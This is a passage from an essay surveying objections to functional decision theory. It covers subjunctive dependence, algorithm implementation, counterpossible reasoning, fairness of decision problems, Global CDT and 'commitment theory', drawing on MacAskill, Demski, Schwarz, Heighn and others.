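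Let *q* be the amount by which changing your output from "two boxes" to "one box" raises the chance that box B is full. One-boxing gains you *q* × $1,000,000 on average and costs you $1,000, so it is better when *q* is above 0.001. At 0.0009, two-boxing is better by only $100, and at 0.0011, one-boxing is better by $100. If *q* rises smoothly as S comes to resemble you, this reply works and the comparison with the hotels is fair, because the advice changes exactly where the two options are worth the same, and anyone who misjudges that point loses very little.

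If dependence is all or nothing, *q* goes from 0 to 0.98 in a single step, assuming that the finished predictor is right 99% of the time. One-boxing loses you $1,000 just before the step and gains you $979,000 just after it. CDT can produce leaps like this too, since moving a wire slightly can complete a circuit, but then the current flows and things turn out differently. The tiny change to S needn't alter what is in anybody's box, so I think MacAskill is right to find FDT's leap implausible.

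Levinstein and Soares treat subjunctive dependence as implementing the same function. Two things either do that or don't, so this looks like the all-or-nothing version. An agent's uncertainty can soften the jump. If you assign probability *r* to S running your algorithm, then *q* is 0.98 × *r*, and you should one-box once *r* passes about 0.00102. But an agent that knew every detail of S would still face the jump. Demski's fairy tale suggests a dependence that comes in degrees, which would remove the jump, but nobody has explained how to measure the degrees.

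One defender of FDT argued in July 2026 that the advice should change more than once. On this view, you should two-box against someone who predicts your choice from your nationality, and usually against a shrewd person with good intuitions about people. You should one-box against a predictor that actually simulates you. But if you can tell whether you are in the simulation, you should one-box inside it and two-box outside it.

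### Two calculators

All of this assumes that there is a fact about whether S runs your algorithm, which MacAskill denies. He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land, which shows a minus sign whenever you would expect none and omits it whenever you would expect one. If you enter 6288 + 1048, the first shows 7336 and the second shows −7336. If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the second calculator works out the sum and then negates it, which is a different algorithm. If the sign marks positive numbers in that country, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes, and which algorithm each one runs is a matter of interpretation. So even when a predictor simulates you, whether FDT recommends one-boxing or two-boxing depends on how the simulation is interpreted.

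A commenter on the critique replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that you can turn either into the other by relabelling its outputs. If your simulation answers in French, you can see that "one box" goes with "une boîte" and "two boxes" with "deux boîtes", and that the first pair makes you richer. Heighn says instead that the algorithms are different but share the function that finds the sum, and that the foreign calculator then does something extra. In 2026 another commenter proposed testing whether knowing one process's output helps you work out the other's. This test doesn't help with a sum you have already done, but it works for finding copies of yourself, because you don't yet know what you will choose.

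These replies answer MacAskill's calculator example. FDT requires only that one calculator's result determine the other's, not that both run the same algorithm, and one result determines the other whatever the minus sign means. MacAskill expects any account of dependence between different algorithms to face the same problem, but his example doesn't establish that.

His other point is harder to answer. If you can relabel things freely, you will find your algorithm in far too many places. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. The philosopher Shagrir notes that on such views a human and a rock have the same functional organisation. MacAskill needs only the weaker claim that one system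 usually implements many algorithms. Some process in the US economy might then happen to implement yours. When you imagined your algorithm giving a different output, you would also have to imagine a different economy, and let that affect which boxes you took.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued that Putnam's proof fails, and gave an account on which a physical system must meet a very strong constraint to implement a particular automaton. A commenter who recommended this account to Bentham's Bulldog said that the economy would have to contain something like a full simulation of a human brain, and that if it did, they were willing to say your choices slightly influence it. But Shagrir argues that even on Chalmers's theory, a system can implement several automata at once.

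How much this matters depends on how much detail you include when you describe the algorithm. In full detail, a person's decision algorithm is so complicated that an accidental copy is very unlikely, but a predictor with a rough model of you isn't running that algorithm either. If you describe the algorithm only as something that outputs one of two answers, the predictor's model fits the description, but so does a light switch. FDT needs a description that fits the predictor's model but not the switch, and a theory of implementation doesn't supply one.

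Demski agrees that a successful account must not tie your choice to the economy, and calls this one of the main obstacles. Demski also thinks we need facts about computation anyway. For example, if suffering depends on which computations are going on in an organism, there needs to be a fact about which ones are. This is a good reply to someone who holds a computational theory of mind, but such a theory requires only facts about which computations are happening. FDT also requires facts about what would have happened if one of them had come out differently.

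### Supposing the impossible

A computation can't have a different output from the one it has, so FDT relies on counterpossibles. Schwarz compares this to mathematicians supposing that there is a largest prime. They accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and conclude that the supposition was false. But everything follows from a contradiction. An FDT agent that reasoned this way would conclude that if its algorithm output "two boxes", box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

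Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would stay coherent. While the agent supposes the impossible output, it presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic. Some of that arithmetic entails that the supposition is false, so the agent is certain of the premises but rejects the conclusion, which violates the laws of probability. It also isn't clear what else changes under the supposition. If your algorithm in fact one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and pays in Parfit's hitchhiker, you may not be able to imagine it two-boxing while still assuming that it pays. In that case, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

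MacAskill tried the exercise with the sum from Yudkowsky and Soares, imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he ends up imagining a world without atoms, electrons or anything of value, which doesn't help him choose a box.

Schwarz wondered why FDT needs impossible suppositions when you could instead suppose that you are the kind of agent who one-boxes, which is possible. Kocurek develops this idea. "My decision algorithm" can pick out different functions in different possible worlds, much as "the tallest building" can pick out different buildings. You can then suppose that you have a different algorithm without supposing that any mathematical fact is different. Kocurek thinks that this gives FDT the verdicts its advocates want in Newcomb's problem, and that it suits people, who rarely know what algorithm they follow. It suits an artificial agent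 less well if the agent can read its own source code.

The online essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for not taking this route. An agent that imagines running a different function must also imagine that everyone who predicts the old function gets the new function's answers. Kocurek's reading works when the predictor has examined you, because the predictor would have found a different algorithm if you had had one. But a twin in another room would keep her own algorithm even if you imagined having a different one, so you would lose your reason to cooperate.

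Kocurek also argues that an agent can suppose a contradiction and still have coherent probabilities. Such an agent is in effect changing what words like "not" mean in its own reasoning. A theorist who describes the agent can keep using those words in the ordinary way, and in the theorist's language the agent's probabilities still obey the axioms. But Kocurek leaves it to context which changes of meaning are reasonable, so Schwarz's question about what to hold fixed remains open.

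Demski answers the coherence worry with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. An agent using it doesn't have to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows, so it can be unsure what its own algorithm will output. But so far researchers have used the method only to define what an agent should expect on learning what its algorithm outputs, which Demski admits is closer in spirit to EDT.

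Demski also points to a toy model called modal UDT, whose agent is deterministic and will take only one action. Roughly, the agent looks for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, then to the next best, and so on. It counts an action as possible if it can't prove that it won't take it, so it can compare actions it will never take. Demski finds it slightly awkward to call this FDT, because it doesn't use FDT's graphs. The model does show that an agent can compare actions it won't take without reaching absurd conclusions, at least in small, fully specified problems.

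### Does CDT have the same problem?

Demski said that the difficulty of defining counterpossibles is serious enough to seem damning if some other approach avoids it, but argued that none does. The argument was that physics is mathematics, so asking what would happen if you acted otherwise is ultimately asking about a mathematical impossibility, even for a CDT agent. Another commenter replied that you can describe a physical system mathematically, change its state by hand and calculate what follows. The change violates physical law, but the result is well defined. Demski accepted this and withdrew the argument, adding that one has to say more than "physics is math".

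Demski has other arguments that don't rest on that slogan. An EDT agent runs into trouble if it can prove what it will do, because it then has to condition on actions it knows it won't take. CDT, like FDT, needs somebody to supply its graph. We have methods for discovering causes, but Demski isn't sure that causal structure is always easier to learn than the structure FDT needs. A robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than that the two are causally independent.

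Schwarz denies that CDT involves impossible suppositions. When a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if you took one box, they imagine that your decision function outputs "one box" and your body carries it out. Bentham's Bulldog quotes this passage with approval. A commenter replied that David Lewis's version of CDT relies on the closest possible world in which you act differently, and asked whether there is any fact about which world is closest. The question is fair, but CDT gives clear answers in most everyday cases without settling it. FDT needs an answer to its own version of the question even in Newcomb's problem.

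### The 2026 restatement

Bentham's Bulldog made this the main objection to FDT in June 2026. Unless the predictor is running an exact simulation of you, FDT's advice depends on what her algorithm would have output in an impossible world where yours output something else. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that there is clearly no fact about that, and that FDT therefore gives no advice in nearly every case.

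An obvious repair, asking what you would expect if you learned that your algorithm outputs "one box", turns FDT into a version of EDT. It recommends one-boxing when the predictor looks for a gene, and not smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Counting only correlations with other algorithms would exclude the lesion, which isn't an algorithm. But Bentham's Bulldog changes the story so that an algorithm checks whether you have the lesion and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. The repaired theory again recommends not smoking. FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that doesn't come down to how often their outputs match and that ignores irrelevant likenesses, such as telling similar jokes.

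One commenter answered that FDT can use proof in place of correlation. Suppose you are a program in a red room, playing the prisoner's dilemma against a twin in a blue room. The twin's code is in a language identical to yours except that upper and lower case are swapped. If you assume that your program outputs "cooperate", you can prove that your twin cooperates too, because swapping the colours makes no difference to the reasoning and translating the code never changes what it does. This refutes the claim that FDT applies only to exact copies. It doesn't obviously extend to a human predictor who knows you well, since nobody can prove much about her from your source code.

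Another commenter asked whether Bentham's Bulldog had ever seen a decision problem that FDT's proponents couldn't answer. Some cases need estimates, such as how strongly your decision to vote is linked to other people's, but the commenter attributed that to the world rather than the theory. Proponents tend to agree on the standard cases, which suggests they share an idea of what depends on what, but they may be relying on judgement where the theory should supply a rule.

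The defender who wrote in July 2026 proposes to stop looking for a definition. Instead, an agent starts with CDT's recommendation and looks for parts of the world that match its own decision process under some relabelling. It uses whatever methods people already use to tell whether two programs do the same thing, and weights each match by the probability that it is real. It departs from CDT only if acting on a match would lead to a better outcome. This excludes the economy, because nobody has found a match there that an agent could use.

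This version can also use a randomised trial to distinguish a predictor who simulates you from one who checks for a gene. You could give randomly chosen people an extra reason to one-box and see whether the predictions change with their decisions. If they don't, the predictor is relying on something your decision can't affect, and you should two-box. Dependence is now a matter of degree, so the advice no longer has to change abruptly at an arbitrary point. However, two agents facing the same boxes may get different advice because one has found a match that the other missed.

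## Does functional decision theory earn more utility, and would that make it right?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that its followers get more of what they want out of life. Whatever theory you hold, they say, you would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, so it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were a different one, whose textbooks you had to hide from her. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill accepts the spirit of this test, but he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle what they are measuring, and he doubts that any precise version of the test favours FDT.

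### Several meanings of "more utility"

When Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does better, they most often seem to mean that agents who follow it end up with more utility over their lives. In other passages they mean the average over many repeats of one dilemma, or the agent's expected utility, without saying at what point in the dilemma they calculate it. Sometimes they claim only that FDT wins in problems they call fair. They also praise the FDT agent for choosing what goes best across the worlds it imagines, even if it does badly in the actual world.

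These measures can rank the two theories differently. In the transparent-box problem, a CDT agent leaves with $1,000 more than an FDT agent if both boxes are full, but before the prediction, the CDT agent can expect far less than the FDT agent.

The claim holds up in the paper's main examples when utility is averaged over repeats. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion problem. The FDT agent averages $990,000 from the boxes and gains another $1,000 by smoking. The EDT agent also averages $990,000 but doesn't smoke. The CDT agent averages $11,000 from the boxes and gains $1,000 by smoking. All three have the same chance of cancer, assuming that people with the lesion are no likelier to hold one theory than another. On average, the FDT agent therefore finishes $1,000 ahead of the EDT agent and $979,000 ahead of the CDT agent.

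Causal decision theorists can accept these sums, but they deny that the sums show which act is rational. A CDT agent facing the boxes calculates that taking both has the higher expected utility, and the dispute is about whether that is the right way to calculate expected utility. MacAskill therefore says that citing FDT's success in the classic cases begs the question. He is right if "success" means expected utility, but not if it means average winnings, which both sides can count in the same way.

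### Acts, dispositions and procedures

MacAskill uses two distinctions from moral philosophy to explain what has gone wrong. One concerns what a theory evaluates, which could be acts, characters, motives, dispositions or sets of rules. You can also judge some of these by means of others. In Hooker's rule-consequentialism, for example, the best rules are those with the best consequences, and the right act is the one that conforms to them, even if another available act would have better consequences.

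The other distinction is between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In chess, the standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who thought about nothing else would play badly. Players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and still do more good by being honest and kind than by calculating.

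MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly looking for the best decision procedure, and then calling an act right if it conforms to that procedure. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts directly, so he finds it odd to treat FDT as their rival. He adds that the best procedure for a person wouldn't look like any of the three, because going through every possible act and state of the world would take years.

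Demski avoids the point about computing power by evaluating only an algorithm's output on one particular input. You can ask which output would be best in Newcomb's problem without asking whether a human brain could run FDT all the time. Demski also denies that MacAskill's distinctions count against FDT. Its supporters believe that the levels should agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policy and the best policy picks the best acts. Distinguishing the levels clarifies this claim but doesn't refute it. However, MacAskill rejects this premise, so supporters can't use it to show him that FDT's acts are right.

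### What to hope for your daughter

The decision procedure you should want your daughter to follow depends on where she lives and what you know. If people there burn followers of FDT at the stake, MacAskill hopes she follows any other theory. Now suppose a long-dead predictor has already filled the opaque box. If MacAskill doesn't know what is in it, he hopes she follows EDT or FDT, since one-boxers usually find a million dollars. If he has looked inside, he hopes she follows CDT, because taking both boxes gets her an extra $1,000 whatever he saw.

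He also says that if she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she adopts EDT. This example is weaker because her decision theory doesn't change her genes. If the case works like the smoking lesion, EDT only makes her give up the pleasure of smoking. Hearing that she follows EDT is good news about her health only if people with the gene are less likely to adopt it.

That reveals a problem with the daughter argument. Yudkowsky and Soares fault EDT agents for choosing whatever would be the best news, yet they support FDT by saying it would be great news to hear that your daughter follows it. They could ask instead which theory you should teach her. If nobody has made predictions about her yet, a CDT parent could agree to teach her something like FDT, because the lessons would affect what predictors later do. But if the predictor has already made its prediction, a CDT parent would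 teach her to take both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory does best in every problem, since a mind reader could, for example, give $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT. So they restrict their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that dilemma. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons.

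This is a reasonable way to compare theories, but it means giving up the argument about the daughter. If she lives among people who burn followers of FDT, their unfairness is no reason to want her to follow FDT.

### Which problems are fair?

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while agents with other theories may win. The punisher looks only at what people do, so the game seems to meet the definition of fairness, but it is plainly unfair to Fiona. A better test would compare how she does with how a CDT agent does against a copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to make such adjustments in general.

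Demski concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares should have defined "fair" exactly for at least a simple setting, and proposes single-player extensive-form games, which represent choices as a branching tree and which Demski also uses to analyse Bomb. A player who can't tell two points on the tree apart must follow the same strategy at both. A simulation of the player that sees what the player sees is therefore another point at which the player moves.

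Nothing in the tree specifies which theory the player holds, so nobody in it can punish FDT as such. For the same reason, Fiona's copy makes the game no harder for an FDT agent than for anyone else. If the copy's move is a fixed fact about the game, any player can do the opposite. If the copy is of whoever is playing, everyone who settles on a definite option loses.

In these games, "gets the most utility" clearly means "has the highest expected payoff at the start of the tree", which is UDT's standard. Demski admits that the model leaves out uncertainty about logic and games with several players, and the 2017 paper focuses on the logical cases.

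*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong post from the summer of 2026, argues that unfair problems can be set aside because they cancel out. In Newcomb's Revenge, you can take $1,000, and you also get $1,000,000 if a simulation of you takes both boxes in what it believes is the ordinary Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent gets $1,001,000 and an FDT agent gets $1,000. In Newcomb's Apology, you get the million if the simulation takes one box instead, so the payoffs are reversed. If you give the two problems equal weight, they don't affect which theory scores higher. The comparison then depends on the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where FDT earns $999,000 more than CDT if the predictor is perfect.

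This works only if the weights are equal. Equal weights are a sensible assumption if you know nothing about the world, but a real society might well punish followers of one theory more than followers of another.

A commenter on the post objected that you could also define fairness so that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the predictor punishes people for taking the causally most useful option, which is what CDT tells them to do. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition is more neutral, since it doesn't mention anyone's reasons for acting. But a CDT supporter can accept the definition, agree that FDT agents win more money in fair problems, and still ask why that makes their acts rational.

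### Two sandwiches

MacAskill objects that Demski's standard, expected utility calculated from the prior, doesn't appear in the paper and gives the wrong answer in an ordinary case. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and found you prefer hummus. You should obviously have the hummus, but avocado is the better choice by your prior.

Demski answers that the prior is for comparing policies, and a policy can depend on what you learn. Suppose your prior gave a 70% chance that you would prefer avocado, and eating the sandwich you prefer is worth 1 and eating the other is worth 0. Always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.7. Choosing whichever you turn out to prefer has an expected value of 1, so it is the best policy by the prior. Under that policy, you choose hummus once you learn that you prefer it.

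FDT's formula gives the same result. Changing the output for the input "I prefer hummus" makes a difference only in worlds where you get that input, and in those worlds hummus is better. So MacAskill's example fails. Judging by the prior gives strange advice only when what you would do after an observation affects what happens to you in worlds where you never make that observation. Predictors create that situation, but the sandwich example has no predictor.

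### Would you choose to keep your theory?

MacAskill says that CDT and EDT could also be judged best if you picked the right possible worlds for the comparison. Demski agrees that each theory is best by its own standard, but points out that CDT and EDT agents would often switch to FDT if they could choose a procedure for later problems, while an FDT agent would keep FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory should recommend its own use, and CDT fails this test. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay up to $979,000 to become a one-boxer, because the change would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would pay nothing to become a non-smoker in the lesion problem, because that wouldn't affect the lesion. An EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because it would take both boxes if it saw they were full, and the predictor knows this.

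Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that CDT gives different advice before and after the prediction. Their position makes sense, because becoming a one-boxer before the prediction affects what is in the box, while taking one box afterwards doesn't. Derek Parfit gives a similar example in *Reasons and Persons*. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him too irrational to respond to threats. Parfit says that taking the drug is rational but that what the man does under its influence isn't. The argument from self-endorsement assumes that a rational procedure can produce only rational acts, so it begs the question against anyone who accepts Parfit's description.

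A theory can't be correct just because it recommends its own use, either. The rule "pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, and never change your theory" recommends its own use, but it is a terrible rule.

A CDT agent would not switch to exactly FDT either. If it changes itself on Tuesday, it has no reason to make itself one-box against a predictor who scanned it on Monday, because the change can't affect a prediction made the day before. LessWrong writers call the procedure it would adopt instead "son of CDT".

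There is also some doubt about whether FDT endorses itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that it does so in fair problems, as far as they know. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a problem in which the published formula doesn't. Someone clones a deterministic agent and has the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, one as the guard and the other as the inmate. The payoffs, in units of utility, are:

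| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inmate cooperates | inmate 3, guard 4 | inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | inmate 5, guard −4 | inmate −1, guard 0 |

The copies know their roles, so they have different inputs. An FDT agent that finds itself the guard asks what its function should output on the input "guard", and holds the output for "inmate" fixed. Defecting is then better whatever the inmate does. The inmate reasons the same way, so both defect and get 0 and −1. If both had followed the policy of cooperating in either role, they would have got 4 and 3. An agent that expected to play this game would want to follow that policy instead of the published version of FDT.

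A commenter pointed to a footnote where Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies. That version cooperates, and the post's author accepted the correction. So the example counts against the formula in the paper, but not against the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

### Global CDT

MacAskill thinks you can keep what is attractive about FDT without adopting it. In what he calls Global CDT, you apply CDT to everything you can evaluate, including acts, dispositions, sets of rules, and kinds of person to be. In each category, the right option is the one with the highest causal expected utility.

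His example is the prisoner's dilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. With the payoffs Yudkowsky and Soares use, defecting gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the other player cooperates, and $1,000 instead of nothing if they defect. So defecting is the right act if, as MacAskill adds, the other player would make poor use of the money.

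But suppose that other people can tell what sort of person you are, and cooperate only with cooperators. Then a cooperator gets $1,000,000 a game and a defector gets $1,000, so a cooperator is the right kind of person to be. The same is true if you will play repeatedly, or if people give you the chance to cooperate only if you've done so before. Similarly, MacAskill says that paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is the wrong act but comes from the right disposition. He doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so nothing is both.

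Global CDT covers many of the cases that make FDT appealing, but not all of them. Suppose you play a prisoner's dilemma once against your psychological twin, who is in another room and can't observe you. Becoming a cooperator now has no effect on her. Global CDT therefore favours neither cooperating nor becoming a cooperator, but an FDT agent cooperates.

Demski thinks MacAskill could close even this gap by adding to the list your algorithm's output on a given input. If changing that output also changes what your twin or a simulation of you does, then Global CDT itself implies that the best output is "cooperate" in the twin case and "Left" in the Bomb case. Demski is puzzled that MacAskill can go this far and still see no clear sense in which FDT gets more utility. MacAskill could answer that there is no fact about which algorithm you are running. If he grants that there is, he has to accept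 that FDT picks the best outputs and argue instead that rationality is about acts.

### Can the best kind of agent act irrationally?

Bentham's Bulldog, who posts on LessWrong as omnizoid, debated this with Heighn in September 2023. The exchange began with *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn's response to a post that had called FDT crazy. It soon focused on one example. Someone who predicts people almost perfectly creates only people they expect to cut off their own legs once they exist. You would most like to exist with legs, but you would rather exist without them than not exist. Given that you already exist, should you cut off your legs?

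An FDT agent cuts off its legs, because agents whose algorithm gives any other answer are almost never created. Omnizoid thinks this is plainly irrational, because you already exist and keeping your legs won't change that. FDT may describe the kind of agent it is good to be, but omnizoid thinks it is a terrible account of what to do.

Heighn says that whether it is wise to do something and whether you should want to be an agent that does it are the same question, because the only way to do something is to have a decision procedure that does it. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5* adds that, as in the Bomb case, you also make the decision in the predictor's head, here before you are created.

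Being an agent that cuts off its legs can have effects that the cutting doesn't, such as getting you created in this case, even though you can't do the cutting without being such an agent. Heighn's two questions have the same answer only if the predictor's use of your procedure counts as part of your decision, as it does under FDT. Omnizoid denies that it counts, but also begs the question by assuming that your decision begins when you come into existence.

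Omnizoid also shows that holding the correct theory can be bad for you. A demon might give a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT, or gangs might beat up followers of FDT. These cases don't refute Heighn, whose claim is about agents who perform a certain act, because the demon and the gangs don't care what anyone does. The case of cutting off your legs is a better example, but Omnizoid and Heighn disagree about whether doing so is irrational.

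One reader asked omnizoid to describe the disagreement without using the word "rational". Another answered that one side asks which act is most useful in this situation, while the other asks which decision algorithm is most useful in general and what it would recommend here. On this description, both sides can be right, because the most useful algorithm can sometimes pick a useless act. They would then disagree only about which question a theory of rational choice should answer.

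### A theory of commitment

In July 2026, Elias Schmied, who wrote the Bomb* version of MacAskill's example, proposed to settle the argument by giving the questions different names. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied suggests using "decision theory" for the study of which choices are rational and "commitment theory" for the study of how to bind your future self to choices that aren't. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself in advance to refuse a blackmailer who can predict you, if you can. You won't foresee every such situation, so Schmied suggests making one "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

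Someone who keeps this commitment acts like an FDT agent. They pay the driver, and if they ever see the bomb, they take it. But they don't have to believe these acts are rational, or that they can affect the past. Schmied thinks people can make such a commitment, much as telling yourself to get up early can get you out of bed. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* is more doubtful, because however firmly you resolve to wash the dishes tomorrow, you still have to decide when tomorrow comes.

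This is close to Global CDT, but Schmied thinks MacAskill's view fails in a case called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she gives you, say, $1,000 if she predicts that you would have paid her $100 on tails. It lands tails, and she asks for the $100. Before the toss, being someone who pays was worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100, or $450. Now suppose that the coin is deterministic, so heads was never possible, and that you hadn't thought about such cases until you learned the result. Global CDT evaluates even your dispositions by what you know now, and you know that paying gets you nothing, but someone who had made the great commitment would still pay.

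The objection depends more on your lack of foresight than on whether the coin is random. Global CDT tells you to become someone who pays if you choose your dispositions before you know how the coin lands, but not if you choose them afterwards. This is true whether the result was already determined or truly random. A commenter suggested repairing Global CDT by asking what disposition an ideally rational version of you would have adopted at some earlier point. But MacAskill may not want a repair. He can say that someone who has already lost the toss, and never committed to anything, should keep the $100. Calling that a failure assumes that you ought to pay, so the objection works only for people who already agree with FDT about the case.

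Yudkowsky, who defends FDT, also objected to Schmied's proposal. He argued that a CDT agent who made the great commitment would become "son of CDT", which isn't the same as FDT. Schmied had already answered in a footnote that the difference matters only if someone was predicting you in great detail before you made the commitment, and that nobody was predicting human beings that way.

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, objected to giving up the word "rational". Dai thinks getting the word's meaning right matters more than making FDT's advice easier to accept. Before conceding that we should force our future selves to be irrational, Dai wants to rule out the simpler account that we should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments, and doesn't regard commitment theory as the final truth. Schmied thinks FDT's supporters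 are closer to being right, but that defending the claim that burning to death is the correct decision raises questions about whether other possible worlds are real.
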